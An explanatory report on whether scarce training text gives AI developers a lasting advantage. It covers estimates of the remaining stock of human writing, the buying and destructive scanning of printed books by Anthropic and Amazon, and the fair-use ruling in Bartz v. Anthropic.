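# Scarce training data and control over information: whether data access gives AI developers a lasting advantage

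## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI companies build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, from very large collections of text. They have already used much of the open web, and they now also buy, license or scan material that is harder to get, such as printed books, news archives and private databases. Critics argue that this could give a few companies a lasting lead over their competitors and control over knowledge that nobody else can access.

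In 2026, *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* (404 Media) reported on a trade in printed books for AI training, and Fortune (2026) described unusual bulk orders reaching second-hand booksellers in Germany and Switzerland. In August, *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (Axios) reported that more than a dozen civil society groups had asked the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, to investigate companies that buy, scan and destroy books. Demand Progress Education Fund (2026) and its co-signers warned that a few firms could become "sole custodians" of works that exist nowhere else. Anthropic, whose programme the groups describe, told the BBC that it does not buy and destroy rare or antiquarian books, according to Fast Company Middle East.

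People on both sides each use "data", "model" and "knowledge" for several different things, and part of their disagreement disappears once we separate those meanings.

### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Tokens are chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers.

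The function's output for a given input depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with 2x + 5 and 4x + 7, which have the same form but can give different results for the same x because their numbers differ. A large language model has billions of weights, and training sets them.

The weights start out random, so the model's output is gibberish at first. The training software takes a passage from the corpus, the stored collection of texts, and checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the passage reads "the Peace of Westphalia" and "Westphalia" is one token. If the model gives it a probability of 2 per cent after "the Peace of", the penalty is about 3.9. At 50 per cent it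 would be about 0.7, and at 100 per cent it would be zero. The software then moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty and goes on to the next passage. Modern models go through this for trillions of tokens. Afterwards developers train the model further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

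Training on each passage slightly adjusts billions of weights that every other passage also adjusts, so the model doesn't store each book in a separate place. The weights stay fixed once training ends. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a data cutoff of 30 September 2024, so its training data did not include text written after that date.

### Corpus, weights and product

The corpus is a set of files that its holder can read, search, copy or delete. Most developers keep theirs private, but the research institute AI2 published one, called Dolma. According to Barolo, it contains three trillion tokens distilled from roughly 200 terabytes of raw text, with 85.3 per cent coming from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web.

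Training produces a model's weights, which are much smaller than the corpus. Three trillion tokens are about 12 terabytes of plain text, while seven billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 14 gigabytes, roughly a thousandth as much. Larger models have more room, though developers also train them on more text. The weights therefore hold an incomplete and inexact record of the corpus. Nobody can look up a book in them, and the only way to find out what they retain of it is to run the model and examine its output.

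The product is what customers use. It consists of the weights and whatever the company has built around them, such as instructions, filters, a search tool or a connection to outside documents. A chatbot can therefore discuss last week's news with weights that date from last year, and it can decline to discuss something its weights retain.

Companies control these things separately. Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but as Barolo puts it, "open weights does not mean open data", and the developers kept the corpora private. OpenAI and Anthropic keep both the weights and the corpora of their leading models private and sell access to the product. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of research models, is released in full, though its weights and corpus carry different licences. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers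 disclose about training, counts the size of the data and direct outside access to it as separate items, since a company can publish a token count without letting anyone see the data.

The distinction between the corpus, the weights and the chatbot matters for the fear of censorship. Demand Progress Education Fund warns that a private training database is open to "silent deletion". If a company deletes a book from its corpus, the models it has already trained do not change, but the next model will be trained without the book, and scholars who later gain access to the corpus will not find it there. If the company instead instructs its chatbot to avoid a subject, users notice the effect the same day, but the corpus and the weights do not change. Releasing the weights would permanently end the company's control over that model but would not give anyone the book.

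### Why a text can be shared, and how it becomes exclusive

Economists call a good non-rival if many people can use it at once without using it up. Text is non-rival, unlike oil, because two developers can train on the same novel without either getting less out of it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) adds that some data does wear out. For example, exam questions for testing models lose their value once models have trained on the answers. Ordinary prose mostly doesn't lose value in this way.

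Because text is non-rival, a developer gains an advantage from a text only by keeping rivals away from it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) explains that copying costs almost nothing, so in an open market the price of information falls towards zero, and anyone who wants a return on it has to limit its spread. They can do this through copyright, contracts, logins, blocks on web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) or secrecy. Sellers also keep data secret because of what Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the verification paradox: a buyer cannot judge a dataset without seeing it, but may copy it once they have. Even so, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that most licences for AI training data are non-exclusive, because an owner who can sell the same text several times usually prefers to.

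In this report, an exclusive holding is a text that one developer can train on and its rivals cannot lawfully or practically obtain. Any number of developers can train on the same text, but only one buyer can own a given printed copy, so destroying that copy shuts rivals out only if it was their last route to the text. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit that authors brought against the company, the judge found the scanning of purchased books to be fair use partly because Anthropic had destroyed the print copy and had not passed on the digital one. Not sharing the scan helped make it lawful and also keeps it from rivals, but it does not stop a competitor from buying another copy of the book and doing the same.

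The two sides often talk past each other because one is counting works and the other copies. Demand Progress Education Fund calls human writing from before generative AI "a finite resource with an inelastic supply". That is true of works by definition, since nobody can add to what was written before generative AI. Jack Nicastro replied in the magazine *Reason* that publishers can print more copies and that out-of-print books are often abundant, an argument that the technology think tank ITIF summarized in *AI Companies Are Destroying Books* (2026). That is true of most books. If forty copies of a local history from 1974 survive, a company that buys and pulps one leaves thirty-nine, any of which would serve a rival equally well. If a library has scanned a copy, the text no longer exists only on paper.

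Nicastro's reply is weaker for the books that the campaigners have most in mind, which are foreign, small-press and older titles that survive in a handful of copies and that no one has digitized. A reprint needs a surviving copy, and usually a rights holder who can be found and is willing. The campaigners concede that no one knows how many of the destroyed books fall into this group. A text can also be out of reach for most developers even when several custodians hold a scan of it. Cohen and Hansen (2024), in *Books are Big AI's Achilles' Heel*, put the number of books published since the invention of printing at well over 100 million and the number that Google has scanned at over 40 million. Google's partner libraries hold those scans too, but they may not be free to give them to an AI start-up.

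### The six links

With these terms in hand, the claim that scarce text gives AI companies lasting power comes apart into six steps.

1. Usable text is scarce. Developers are running short of good human writing that they have not yet trained on, so a fresh supply is worth having.
2. Some of it becomes exclusive. One developer gets text that its rivals cannot obtain.
3. The model absorbs it. Training carries the content of that text into the weights, where the model can draw on it.
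4. The model improves, by enough for users to notice or pay for.
5. Rivals cannot make up the difference with other text, with text that models write, with the outputs of stronger models or with better engineering.
6. The holder gains informational influence, the power to affect what many people read, believe or can check.

The first five steps concern commercial advantage, which requires all of them. If each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, a lasting lead is only about 33 per cent likely. Each step can also be partly true, and may hold in one field but fail in another. Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, points out that data which matters for consumer search may be of little use in legal research or chip design. An exclusive archive of mining surveys could make one company's model the best available for geologists without affecting the general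 market.

Informational influence is a claim about power over knowledge, and it can be true without the other five. Campaigners tend to combine it with claims about who can build good models. Common Dreams, in *'Hoard and Destroy'?* (2026), quoted a warning of a future in which only the richest firms can build good models and those firms are also "the sole holders of humanity's written works". Either could happen without the other. Goldin (2026), in *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This*, argues that when the only surviving copy of a book sits in a system no outsider can consult, nobody can verify what it says. This harm requires only that a company hold the sole copy. Readers would lose the means of checking the text even if the company never trained on the scan, or trained on it and got no better model.

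A company could also gain influence without exclusive text. If many people consult its chatbot every day, it affects what they believe, even if it trained on the same public web pages as everyone else. Vincent and colleagues argue that power concentrates because information is so easy to copy. Its producers, they say, cannot charge for it, and the gains go to whoever has the scale to process it and control the channels that distribute it. If they are right, keeping every archive open to every developer would not by itself prevent power from concentrating. A company could also have a commercial advantage without this influence. A firm with the best circuit-design model in the world might earn a great deal from it without affecting what anyone thinks about history.

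### The main positions

Campaigners and copyright groups see enclosure, the conversion of a shared inheritance into private property. Demand Progress Education Fund speaks for the campaigners, and Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI Developers' Trail of Book Destruction*, objects on behalf of the copyright owners in the Copyright Alliance.

Librarians such as Dan Cohen and Brewster Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive, are more afraid of concentration than of AI. Cohen and Hansen wanted libraries to pool their digitized books into a training collection open to universities and small companies as well as large ones, since otherwise only the richest firms would get these texts. In an interview with Mooney (2026), *Brewster Kahle Is a Creative Force*, Kahle said he was "way into AI" and wanted "a game with many winners".

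Analysts who see ordinary competition among AI developers argue that data can be useful without being indispensable. Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, argue that open and commercial data markets already give developers what they need. Goldstein and Salib (2026), writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*'s online companion, think competition has shifted from amassing text to building virtual environments in which models learn by doing.

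The campaigners and the competition analysts are closer on the law than their tone suggests. Demand Progress Education Fund frames its complaint as input foreclosure, the competition-law term for shutting rivals out of something they need to compete. Abbott would have the authorities investigate a firm that used exclusive contracts to cut rivals off from a truly indispensable input. The two sides disagree about whether any body of text is indispensable.

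## How much unused human text is left

Whether any one body of text is indispensable depends on how much other text there is. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated the stock of public human writing and forecast when a single training run would use all of it. They first forecast 2024 for high-quality text, then moved the date to 2028 when they revised the paper in 2024.

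### Measuring the public web

Nobody has a list of every web page, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index from word frequencies. They chose 100 words, from frequent to rare, measured how common each was in a large sample of cleaned web text, and checked how many results Google reported for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Estimates varied widely between words, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The result counts are also uncertain, because Google's interface for programmers, which they used, reports about twice as many results as its website does for the same search.

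Pages in Common Crawl average about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. The central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. The researchers instead ran a simulation that drew each input from a range of plausible values, which gave a median of 510 trillion and a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. As a cross-check, they made a second estimate from the number of internet users and how much each one writes. That gave 3,100 trillion tokens over the whole history of the internet, which they treat as a ceiling because it includes text that search engines cannot reach.

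Much of this text is not useful for training. In one experiment they relied on, ordinary filters cut a sample of Common Crawl to a fifth of its size, and the best model came from discarding half of what remained. They concluded that developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. Because a model can learn from the same text more than once, they then counted each usable token three to five times.

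Epoch AI estimates the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable, that leaves about 100 trillion, and four training passes over them make 400 trillion. The 300 trillion therefore counts the same text more than once, and the amount of distinct, usable writing is probably nearer 100 trillion tokens.

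### Why the forecast falls between 2026 and 2032

Villalobos and colleagues estimated demand for training data by combining two projections, one of which extrapolates past growth. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. The largest held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, so the trend implies 24 trillion in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028. The 2028 figure exceeds the effective stock.

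The other projection starts from computing power. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with N weights and D training tokens needs C = 6ND operations. Earlier research had found that a fixed amount of computing produces the best model at about 20 tokens per weight, or N = D/20. Substituting gives D = √(20C/6), so the amount of text grows with the square root of the computing, and a developer with a hundred times as much computing would want ten times as much text. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which the projection expected in 2028, would need about 400 trillion tokens. The projection also had the stock of text growing by 0 to 10 per cent a year, reaching roughly that size by 2028.

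Giving the two projections equal weight puts the median date for full use of the text at 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032. Full use comes earlier if developers train smaller models on more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends, as many do because small models are cheaper to run. At five times the recommended ratio of tokens to weights, the projected date is 2027.

If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, even a tenfold error in the estimated stock of text shifts the projected date of full use by less than three years. The forecast is much more sensitive to the growth rate, and if training sets stop growing, developers will never use the whole stock. Progress could continue after full use, because developers could train larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could sustain slowing gains for another three to six years.

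### What developers have disclosed since

Epoch AI also keeps a table of training-set sizes, which runs to August 2025. Three technical reports from 2026 provide later figures: *GLM-5*, from China's Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and *DeepSeek-V4*, from China's DeepSeek.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training tokens | 2.4-fold trend for that year |
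|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 16 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 2024 | 18 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 2025 | 30 trillion | 24 trillion |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | 2025 | 36 trillion | 24 trillion |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 58 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 2026 | 20 trillion | 58 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion | 58 trillion |

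The largest disclosed training sets exceeded the forecast in 2025 and then stopped growing. Individual developers were still catching up (DeepSeek's previous model had used 15 trillion tokens), but none of these 2026 models had a larger training set than Qwen3. On this evidence, the early end of the interval and 2028 both look too soon.

Much of the evidence is missing because the companies with the strongest models mostly do not publish token counts. Epoch AI's table does list 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That is four times the next-largest entry and half the effective stock. But the table gives no method for the figure, and the smaller model that OpenAI released alongside it has 23 trillion, so I would not change the forecast because of it.

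The flattening may mean that developers have found that adding more text is no longer worth the cost, or that they are short of text worth adding. Token counts alone cannot show which explanation is right. The methods in the 2026 reports offer some clues, though more about the quality of the text than its volume.

### What the estimate leaves out

The 300 trillion tokens cover only text that a search engine can reach. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms hold about 760 trillion more, scaling up from Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit by their shares of web traffic. They put messaging apps at over a quadrillion, since Meta's apps alone carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020. The messaging figure is probably too low, because they converted an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, while their own ratio of 0.8 words per token gives about seven tokens. Email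 might add some 625 trillion tokens a year, if a tenth of all messages are unique.

They calculate that adding the closed platforms and private messages would delay full use by only about a year and a half. They also doubt that developers will train on this material at scale, because doing so would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it, much of it is low quality, and it is split among rival companies. That split limits most developers, but it could give a platform's owner a lasting advantage, since the owner can train on text that nobody else can collect.

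The researchers give no separate figure for company records such as engineering reports and contracts, or for subscription archives, and their method cannot detect text that exists only on paper. But their total does include pages whose owners now block AI crawlers.

Images and video are plentiful, but their value as a substitute for text is uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues count one image or one second of video as about 30 tokens, a midpoint between estimates of three and several hundred. On that basis, the web holds images equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and video equivalent to about 1,350 trillion. If the useful part of a video is the speech, a second holds at most five tokens, and the video total falls to a sixth of that or less.

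### Four kinds of scarcity

A shortage of text can mean too little text overall, too little of high quality, too little on a given subject or in a given language, or too little that is free of AI-written material. The evidence differs for each.

Public text is not yet scarce by volume. DeepSeek's corpus of just over 32 trillion tokens is about a third the size of the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text, and the corpus includes code and other material besides web pages.

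The amount of high-quality text is harder to estimate because researchers have no agreed measure of quality. Villalobos and colleagues consider one dataset better than another if it produces a better model of similar size, which doesn't help predict how useful an untried archive would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and describes models as already close to that limit. This is a thirtieth of Epoch AI's effective stock, but it matches Epoch AI's 2022 estimate, which assumed that about half of all good training text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Epoch AI raised its estimate after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections and that models could learn from repeated text. Alibaba and DeepSeek have since trained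 on far more than 10 trillion tokens, so the lower figure cannot be the limit of what developers find usable, though it may be a fair estimate of text that needs little filtering.

There are signs that high-quality text is running short. Zhipu AI trained a classifier, a small program that sorts text, to find pages with factual knowledge among web text of medium to low quality, according to *GLM-5*. A developer with plenty of good pages on obscure facts would have less reason to do this. NVIDIA drew about 49 per cent of the tokens in its first training phase from web text that it had filtered or that models had written. It cut that to 38 per cent in the final phase, when it favoured quality and used a larger share of text from PDF documents. Since some of the web text is synthetic, the disclosed totals overstate how much human writing went into these models.

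The amount of web text varies widely by language. English accounts for about 45 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl. Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), and Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If that 1.3 per cent share holds for tokens, the indexed web contains about 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering and perhaps one or two trillion afterwards. Chinese developers train on around 30 trillion tokens, so most of their training data must be something other than Chinese web text. The 1.3 per cent figure may understate how much Chinese writing exists, since Villalobos and colleagues warn that both Google and Common Crawl may favour the English-speaking world.

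The shortage of text is especially severe in Tamil. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that assembling the corpus for a mainly Tamil model took longer than training it, partly because the developers had to recover text from scanned and badly encoded books. The final corpus had 39.39 billion unique tokens, about one eight-hundredth the size of DeepSeek's. Although 8.8 billion tokens of machine-translated Tamil were available, the developers capped this material at about 1.5 billion because translated instructions had made an earlier model worse.

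Text from older periods is scarce too. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on historical text. The 20-to-1 rule calls for about 145 billion tokens for a model that size. The training run used 140 billion, but only by repeating the corpus about 2.6 times, so the corpus held roughly 54 billion.

Human writing is also getting harder to tell apart from machine writing. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reports that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation. Such signs are not proof, and the figure covers only new pages. If new pages make up a tenth of the web each year, AI-written ones add about 3 per cent a year to the total, so most of the existing stock is still human and the damage is to future supply. DeepSeek now filters out mass-generated pages, partly to avoid model collapse, the degradation that can follow when models train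 on other models' output. Books printed before language models existed, such as one from 1974, don't need this filtering.

### How much text books hold

The volumes that Google digitized from Harvard Library average about 247,000 tokens each, counting only those with available text. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) reports 248 billion tokens across the 1,075,899 volumes in the catalogue. Its average of 230,783 tokens per volume is lower because it includes about 71,000 volumes for which no text was available. The released public-domain portion, 983,004 volumes with 242 billion tokens, also averages close to 247,000 tokens per volume.

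Google has scanned about 40 million books. At 247,000 tokens each, they come to about 9.9 trillion tokens, or 3.3 per cent of the 300 trillion. That percentage understates their share, because the 300 trillion counts each web text several times, but each book is counted only once. The scanned books equal about 10 per cent of the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct text, and would make up nearly a third of a corpus the size of DeepSeek's.

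The real amount is probably lower. Harvard's volumes are mostly old and long, while modern e-books sampled by Villalobos and colleagues average about 141,000 tokens each. At that length, Google's 40 million scanned books would hold about 5.7 trillion tokens. Some of those books must also be different editions or copies of the same work. However, the count also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and a different one can raise Harvard's count by a quarter.

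Estimates of how much text has never been digitized are even rougher. Of the more than 100 million published books that Cohen and Hansen count, at least 60 million are missing from Google's collection. Other libraries, the Internet Archive and publishers hold scans or electronic editions of some of these, and a firm figure would require merging all their catalogues. A reasonable guess is that about half of all published books, at least 50 million, exist only on paper. At 141,000 to 247,000 tokens each, they would hold 7 to 12 trillion tokens, about as much as Google has scanned.

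Obtaining every one of those books would add roughly a tenth to the distinct text available to a developer, which would be useful but hardly decisive, and no developer is close to obtaining them all. Books are more valuable for the periods and languages they cover. Harvard's public-domain volumes amount to less than a thousandth of the effective stock, but they hold over four times as much text as the corpus used in *A Language Model from 1913*. About 60 per cent of the collection dates from between 1820 and 1920, long before the web, and the volumes span more than 250 languages.

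At the average length of Harvard's volumes, the entire Tamil corpus behind *Agaram 2.5B* equals about 160,000 books, allowing for some difference in how tokenizers split Tamil. That many books would make up about one in 800 tokens in DeepSeek's corpus. A company that scanned that many Tamil books and kept them private would hold about as much Tamil text as the model's builders collected from all their sources.

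## Buying, scanning and destroying printed books

AI companies have scanned far more printed books than that. At least two, Anthropic and Amazon, cut the books apart to scan them. Neither company publicized this, so most of the evidence comes from a lawsuit, a few hidden tracking devices and the people who packed or unpacked the parcels.

### From the bookshop to the corpus

Scanning a bound book is slow because a person or a robot has to turn every page. Cutting off the spine lets the loose sheets run through a fast document scanner, and the paper then usually goes to a recycler. Software turns the page images into text. The method is older than the AI boom. Bookshare's *One Machine, 2.6 Million Pages* (2011) describes how an online library for people who cannot read ordinary print cut off spines with an industrial cutter and put 2.6 million pages through one office scanner in four years.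 ARC Document Solutions, an American company that now sells scanning to AI developers, advertises a total of five million images a day in *ARC to Show Ai4 Attendees How Physical Collections Can Become AI-Ready Data* (2026), nearly twice Bookshare's four-year total.

Buyers started with the largest second-hand dealers. Most of Anthropic's books came from Better World Books, World of Books and Thrift Books, according to *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI* by Scott Brown, an American bookseller who has investigated the trade and sold four books into it. By December 2025 those dealers could no longer meet the demand for specialist titles, and orders began to reach small shops through online marketplaces, first Alibris and then Biblio, AbeBooks and Amazon's marketplace. The E-Sylum's *Consuming Mass Quantities... of Books* (2026) reprints that part of Brown's research.

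The orders seem to follow the ISBN, the number publishers have given each edition of a book since about 1970. A buyer with a list of ISBNs can search the marketplaces automatically, order one copy of each edition it lacks, and check the barcode when the parcel arrives. Because the number identifies an edition, a buyer can add a Victorian novel to a corpus by ordering a 1985 paperback of it. But the software can't use the number to tell one copy of an edition from another. A commenter on Brown's newsletter, downtownbrown, described an order for a copy that Ray Bradbury had inscribed, when an unsigned one cost $60 less.

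The orders look strange to booksellers. *AI Is Buying Up Old Books* reports that Kennys, a shop in Galway, received an order for 5,000 books that included decades-old driving manuals, and that nobody called to haggle over the price. *Destructive scanning and the 'fair use' doctrine* (Hyland, 2026) gives agricultural implements in eighteenth-century Africa and marriage litigation in medieval England as typical subjects. David Tobin of Walden Books in London told the Camden New Journal that he had been trying to sell some of the titles for 25 years and that even charity shops had refused them (*Second hand bookdealers report boom in titles 'nobody wanted' to feed A.I*).

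Sellers rarely learn who the final customer is. ISBNdb, the company whose sales pitch 404 Media uncovered, offered to source between 1,000 and a million printed books for AI developers. It has since taken down the web pages advertising the service and told Fortune that it never launched it and never bought or scanned a book for an AI company (Sataua, 2026, *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam'*). Zoom Books, a Canadian recycler behind many of the orders in Australia, says that it resells books intact and recycles only those it cannot place. It would not say whether it sells to AI firms, according to The Next Web's *Booksellers fear their rarest books are being pulped to feed AI*, and Anthropic says it has never bought from Zoom Books. None of the Australian sellers could prove that their books had been destroyed.

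### Project Panama and VGT3

Anthropic's programme, Project Panama, is the better documented of the two because authors who sued the company put more than 4,000 pages of documents into the court record. In a planning document the court unsealed in January 2026, staff called the project "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world" and added, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." The Washington Post published both lines, and Price (2026) excerpted the article in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*.

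The project gathered pace in early 2024 under Tom Turvey, who had helped lead Google Books, Google's programme for digitizing library collections. Within about a year Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars buying millions of books and cutting off their spines, according to beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up's plan to scan and dispose of millions*. The filings mention a "hydraulic powered cutting machine", production-grade scanners and a recycling company that would collect the remains, according to Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn't want us to know that they were destroying millions*.

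The plan covered fewer books than its slogan suggested. Brown reports that Anthropic's lawyers insisted that "book" meant a written work with an ISBN, which excludes nearly everything from before 1970 that no publisher has reissued. He also quotes the company's reason for cutting the books, which was "to provide cost effective conversion." Anthropic says publicly that it buys through ordinary commercial markets. Its denial about rare and antiquarian books does not cover books that are merely hard to find, such as a small-press word list from 1975.

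404 Media found Amazon's operation by tracking a shipment of books. According to FlowingData, a bookseller suspected that an anonymous order for 1,000 books came from an AI company, so the reporter Emanuel Maiberg hid an Apple AirTag in the shipment. It went to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas called VGT3, Maiberg reports in *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*. Amazon told him that it buys books through commercial channels to develop and improve its products and services.

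A worker at the site described the process to Maiberg for *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* (2026). Staff unpack the books and sort them into plastic bins. A receiving team scans the barcodes to see which titles Amazon still needs and removes the duplicates. Managers say the duplicates go back to the vendors, but the worker doubted it. Other staff cut off the bindings, scan the pages and throw the loose sheets into large cardboard boxes, where the pages of different books mix. The worker had seen books from the University of London, papers presented to the British Parliament, German and Russian titles and whole pallets of Japanese books, some still sealed.

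The tracker matches the worker's account, and other employees have written on a forum that all they do at VGT3 is scan books. Together, this is strong evidence of destructive scanning. The purpose has to be inferred, because the worker's colleagues said they did not know what the scans were for. Training is much more likely than reprinting, because the operation takes in books on almost any subject and in almost any language. Amazon's print-on-demand business in the same building could in principle use scanned pages, but it would need the rights to each title.

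A friend of Brown's put a second tracking device in a book being shipped to a warehouse in Kenosha, Wisconsin, a common address for these orders. This device went further than the first, to Las Vegas and then to Mexicali, Mexico, where it stopped at the site of a paper plant that makes recycled products including toilet paper, according to The E-Sylum.

Nobody outside the industry knows how many books have been bought, scanned and destroyed. Brown suggested that the total could easily exceed 50 million, but this is a guess at the order of magnitude. It multiplies the rate ARC says it processes, about two million books a month, over two or three years. That rate is inconsistent with ARC's figure of five million images a day, which comes to 150 million a month, or 75 images per book. At 300 pages a book, the images would cover only about 500,000 books a month. Brown's estimate may also be too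 high because ARC works for manufacturers, universities and libraries as well, and was claiming a lower rate as recently as July. It may be too low because it leaves out whatever Amazon and other scanning firms process themselves.

### What the court decided in Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic cut up its first books to save money. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued in June 2025 by Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gave the company a legal reason to destroy them. The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson had sued Anthropic, which relied on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied and the effect on the market for the original.

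Alsup considered training, the purchased books and the pirated books separately. He held that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative" (Sookman, 2025, *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*). In copyright law, a use is transformative when its purpose differs substantially from the original's, and Alsup thought that learning statistical patterns from a book was very different from selling it to readers.

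That finding did not cover every use of the scans, because Anthropic also kept them in a permanent central library for general purposes beyond training, as Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) explains. Alsup therefore had to decide whether the company could have the library, and he ruled that it could for the books it had purchased. Anthropic owned each printed copy and was entitled to keep it, and the scan replaced that copy while saving shelf space and making the text searchable. "One replaced the other", he wrote, comparing the change to earlier cases about microfilm, according to PPC Land's *Court finds fair use in AI training but rejects piracy defense*. This argument would have failed if Anthropic had scanned a book and then sold the printed copy, because two copies would have existed where it had paid for one.

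Alsup rejected the defence for the more than seven million books that Anthropic had also downloaded from pirate collections. He wrote that pirating books a company could buy is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company trains on them and deletes them at once. He added that he did not need so strict a rule to decide the case, since Anthropic had kept pirated copies after deciding never to train on them again. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reproduces the passage.

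The piracy finding left Anthropic facing a trial over damages. American law sets these at $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, so the worst case for several hundred thousand books was tens of billions of dollars. The company settled for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave final approval in July 2026 to the deal, which covers about 482,000 works, according to DesignRush. That is roughly $3,100 a work. The deal covers far fewer works than the seven million files because many files were duplicates and the class included only books whose owners had registered them with the Copyright Office in time.

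The ruling does not require Anthropic to destroy the books it scans, although Gizmodo's *Used Booksellers Are Racking Up Huge Sales* says it does. Destruction was one of the facts that made the purchased library lawful, but a company that wanted to scan books intact could still argue fair use on other grounds. Many companies will not want to test that argument. Kenneth Heafield, founder of the book-buying start-up Last Token, has posted that his firm's partners "importantly but sadly destroy the books to keep things legal", as quoted by the technology blogger bruceb. The ruling does not bind other courts, and no appeals court will review it in this case because the parties settled.

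### Whether last copies are disappearing

The campaigners admit they cannot count the "last copies", which may mean the last for sale or the last in existence. Losing the last copy for sale matters to a rival developer who wants to buy one, while losing the last copy in existence affects everybody. The evidence on these two kinds of loss is quite different.

Most of the public evidence suggests that scanning rarely destroys the last copy of a book. One bookseller told 404 Media that the very large orders never included very rare books without ISBNs. Books with ISBNs are mainly commercial titles with real print runs, and in many countries publishers must also deposit copies with a national library. The Dutch dealer Pieter de Vries received a list of 3,001 titles, mostly from 2020 and 2021 and from publishers such as Elsevier, Wiley and Oxford University Press, and Sataua reports that the sender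 asked for shipping costs to China. University libraries hold many such books. Susan Benne, who directs the Antiquarian Booksellers' Association of America, said that she and other members had not heard of anyone buying rare books solely for AI training, according to Kiowa County Press' *Destructive AI book scanning practices raise concern for rare books*. bruceb could find no credible report of a last known copy disappearing.

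That last point is weaker than it looks. A bookseller who posts a parcel to a warehouse cannot find out what happened to it, so the loss of a last copy would go unreported. The barcode check at VGT3 does not help either, because it shows only whether Amazon already has a title, not whether anyone else does.

Buying books for scanning appears to often take the last copy of an obscure title off the market. Brown sold four books for a total of $439: a 2006 handbook on analysing aluminium and steel, a 1981 catalogue of theses on Austronesian languages, a 1975 checklist of the languages of Irian Jaya (the western half of New Guinea) and a first edition of a children's book, *Tubby and the Poo-Bah*. One of the four is still in print and the children's book is now a little scarcer, but Brown had the only copies on the market of the other two, apparently the language works. He expects libraries to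 preserve almost everything that AI companies scan, but thinks that many companies working through the same lists could exhaust the commercial supply of tens of thousands of scarce books. Four books are a tiny sample, and small shops like his tend to have more unusual stock than the giant dealers who supplied most of the books.

Derek Walker, who owns an Edinburgh bookshop, told the BBC that a recent academic book with a print run of 100, of which libraries hold 75, may be very rare on the market, but destroying a copy might not be a great loss. He has also sold the only known surviving copy of an eighteenth-century edition. Destroying a book like that would be a greater loss, but books that old have no ISBN. The books most at risk are recent enough to have an ISBN but come from local societies, small presses or countries where libraries collect patchily. A South African dealer told Brown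 that his bulk sales included Afrikaans poetry and obscure local histories, and that he would otherwise have had to dump the books.

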